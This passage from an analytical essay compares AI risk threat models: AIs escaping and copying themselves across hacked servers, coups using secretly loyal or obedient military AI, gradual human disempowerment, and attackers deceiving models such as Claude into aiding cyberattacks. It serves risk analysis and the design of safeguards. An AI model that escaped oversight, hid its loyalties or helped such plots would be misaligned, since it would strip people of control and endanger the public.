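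Other AI systems might also defend us. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if AIs everywhere had different goals from ours and cooperated with each other. But he assumes this cooperation at the start of the essay without arguing for it. If AIs from rival companies had different goals from one another, some of them would have a reason to expose the plot.

People could most easily stop the plan before the AIs had a headquarters, by cutting off any servers that behaved suspiciously. Once the AIs had spread across many sites under different owners' names, closing one site would achieve little. Limiting the number of AIs would help less than one might expect, because a single escaped AI could soon run many copies of itself if there were plenty of spare computers to hack or rent.

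### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered elite KGB troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI wouldn't have to win their loyalty, because developers could build the AI to be loyal.

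An AI army wouldn't have to be large. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The report describes four ways to get that much force from AI.

| Route | How the plotter gets an army | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys one leader, even when the orders are illegal | Officials buy and deploy AI on those terms |
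| Secret loyalty | Military AI secretly serves someone else, such as the head of an AI company | Officials test the AI, miss the loyalty and deploy it |
| Hacking | Someone with much better AI breaks into the military's systems | Officials deploy AI systems that share weaknesses |
| Secret build-up | AI designs and manufactures a private robot army | Nobody notices or stops the factories |

In all but the last of these, someone with authority must first put AI in charge of weapons, but the AI doesn't have to persuade that person. A head of state can argue that the armed forces' robots should obey their commander-in-chief, and generals may fear falling behind a rival that has already automated its forces. War would add to the pressure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that even conflicts that aren't between great powers might make leaders more willing to give AI risky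 powers.

Secret loyalty would be hardest to stop if AI companies had already automated their own research. The head of such a company could replace its engineers with AI that obeys only him, then order it to pass a hidden loyalty on to each new generation of models. No engineers would be left to refuse the order or report it. Outside auditors may be the only people who could still object, and their own AI might be too weak to detect the loyalty.

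A recent dispute shows the limits of one supplier's refusal. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge struck down a parallel designation in August, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even the August ruling left the Pentagon free to use another company's AI.

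Refusal by suppliers is therefore a weaker check than refusal by soldiers. A coup with human soldiers needs hundreds of people to cooperate, but a leader seeking AI soldiers needs only one company to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies could supply them, and each has an 80% chance of refusing to make them obey him alone. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding more suppliers would make a unanimous refusal less likely.

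AI itself could also refuse, and Forethought recommends training military AI to follow the law and disobey anyone who orders a coup. But it is hard to specify what such an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when each side says the other is breaking the law. Armed forces may also not want an AI that can refuse orders. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, and a general might have the same worry about a robot that judges orders for itself.

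The other safeguards put people back into the chain of command. Several officials might have to approve a large operation, or each group of robots might answer to a different officer. Different companies could supply the robots, so that one secretly disloyal model wouldn't control them all. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that countries also insist that their adversaries keep human control of weapons. Americans and Russians both had reason to be glad that a person was on duty in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

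All these checks work best before the armed forces deploy the AI. Afterwards, workers could still strike against the new ruler, but only until AI and robots could do their jobs.

### Giving up control because it pays

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody has to plot anything. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these institutions need people in order to work. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because she has wages of her own to spend.

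If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies have a reason to replace their staff, and those that don't may lose business to those that do. People then have less money to spend and less power to strike. Governments also lose some of their reason to keep citizens educated, healthy and content. If the US government taxed all income at the same rate, workers would supply about 60% of its revenue, because wages have long been about 60% of national income. If wages fell to 6% of national income, workers would supply only 6% of the revenue, and the government would lose much less revenue by ignoring them.

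Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and depend less on taxpayers' consent. An AI-powered police force would weaken citizens further, because it could predict protests and wouldn't refuse to break them up.

The obvious remedy is for governments to tax AI profits and share them out, but the paper objects that people would then depend for their income on a state that didn't depend on them. That is a real danger but not a certainty. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, though it was one before it found any. Voters can evidently influence a government that doesn't depend on their labour, at least in a country where most voters still work.

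AI doesn't have to persuade anyone for this change to happen. Social skill would speed it up in some areas, since people will accept an AI therapist sooner if they like talking to it, but it would make little difference in accounting or freight. In culture, persuasive AI might also make people less able to resist. This threat model would therefore be weaker if AI were poor at influence, but it would still hold.

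*Takeover Not Required* was published as one writer's opinion by MIRI, a non-profit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The essay assumes that an AI will eventually have goals incompatible with human survival, and argues that it won't have to seize control of power grids or banks. It reasons that the most dangerous system will probably also be the most useful one, so people will already have connected it to everything.

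The essay illustrates the pressure with two investment firms that use equally good AI. One has a team study each recommendation before acting, and the other obeys at once. If the AI is better than human traders, the obedient firm makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more, so careful firms either copy it or lose their investors.

People could still switch the AI off, but the essay argues that this gets harder as they come to rely on it. In its example, a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. Switching off the AI would return the hospital to a level everyone recently accepted, but would now look like letting 100 people die every week. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in tribute, but critics objected so strongly that people voluntarily dimmed their lights instead. Switching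 off the AI would also require many countries to agree on the danger.

The Edison story is weak evidence because nobody thought the country was in danger. In spring 2020, most of the world's governments closed schools within weeks because of a new virus, despite the huge disruption and although they agreed on little else. People can evidently shut down important things quickly when they are frightened. But the danger from the virus was already visible in hospitals, while an AI might give no comparable warning. Many people also never accepted that the closures were worthwhile.

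It may also be hard to tell when people have lost control. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who keep the power to sign decisions while machine-run infrastructure determines which decisions are feasible. A minister might be free to reject the AI's plan for the electricity grid but have no other plan that works. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI, so for some time every job may still have a person who appears to be in charge.

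*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also need to explain why nobody reverses course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that concentrated power doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment unless the means of correcting it fail. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation for the lack of correction is that companies enriched by AI can use their money to influence governments and public opinion. This is plausible, but the same companies would face voters who had just lost their jobs.

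Refusal works in this scenario only while people can still do the work without AI. A hospital can switch off its AI for a week if it has kept its doctors in practice, but not if it dismissed them five years ago. Refusal also has to be collective, for example through a law that binds every firm, because a firm that refuses alone is likely to lose to its competitors.

### People who already want to do harm

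An AI doesn't have to recruit a terrorist who asks it for help. The terrorist supplies the motive, money and labor, and lacks only the knowledge. The AI would then be dangerous because of its technical ability, and its social skill would hardly matter.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much a lack of technical knowledge can limit willing attackers. It had trained scientists and plenty of money, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died, and the cult had grown a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have with a purer product and a better way of spreading it. Good technical advice could have made either attack much worse.

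Cyberattacks need even fewer people. In May 2017, the WannaCry program infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it could spread between them without anyone clicking on anything. It exploited a weakness Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so it depended on people who hadn't installed the update. A security researcher stopped it by registering a web address he found in its code.

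AI has since taken over much of the work in some attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. The attackers deceived Claude into helping by claiming to work for a security company that was running legitimate tests.

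A model's refusal is therefore one of the barriers to misuse, but the strength of that barrier varies greatly between companies. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers' models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's scored highest, at 85.7, and Mistral's lowest, at 9.4. When a user asked directly for help with a chemical or biological attack, five developers' models earned an A+. On a harder test, which penalises any answer that leaves the user more capable than general knowledge would, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored above a D+. An attacker can choose the most permissive model, so the average score matters less than the lowest score among models capable enough to help.

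People can also refuse to help at later stages. Many companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer, and a colleague in a laboratory may ask what an experiment is for. An attacker who needs accomplices risks that any one of them will report the plan. These checks can stop a biological attack until the attacker has the finished organism, after which only public health measures can limit the damage. In a cyberattack, the AI company can suspend the attacker's account, and defenders can disconnect or repair their systems, but they may have only minutes to act.

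Precautions against misuse can increase the danger of a coup. Keeping the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists might mean restricting those abilities to one agency or company, whose leaders would then have an advantage over everybody else. Forethought recommends sharing the abilities among several trusted bodies that watch each other, such as auditors and different branches of government. Terrorists would have little more opportunity than if one body held the abilities, provided that all the bodies keep their systems secure.

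### The threat models compared

An AI's poor social skill would not protect against any of these four routes, because the AI can pay or fool people, a leader can replace them, or people have their own reasons to cooperate. But most of the routes still need people to deploy the AI, keep it running or supply materials, so people could delay or stop them by refusing.

In the table, "yes" means that a plan can work only if that premise of the bottleneck argument is false for that plan. Plans that rely on persuasion require the skill premise to be false, and also the reach premise if they need a large audience. The others mostly require the influence premise to be false.

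| Threat model | Dependence | Influence | Skill | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuades its overseers to free it | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI builds a protective public following | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI manipulates officials or generals | No | No | Yes | No |
| Campaigners use AI to win an election | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extremists use AI to find recruits | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI pays an insider or poses as someone trusted | No | Yes | No | No |
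| Vast numbers of AIs overpower humanity | Yes, if they are to outlast people | Yes | No | No |
| A small group stages a coup with military AI | Only for a secret robot army | Yes | No | No |
| People gradually hand over work and decisions | No | Yes | No | No |
| A willing attacker gets technical help from AI | No | Yes | No | No |
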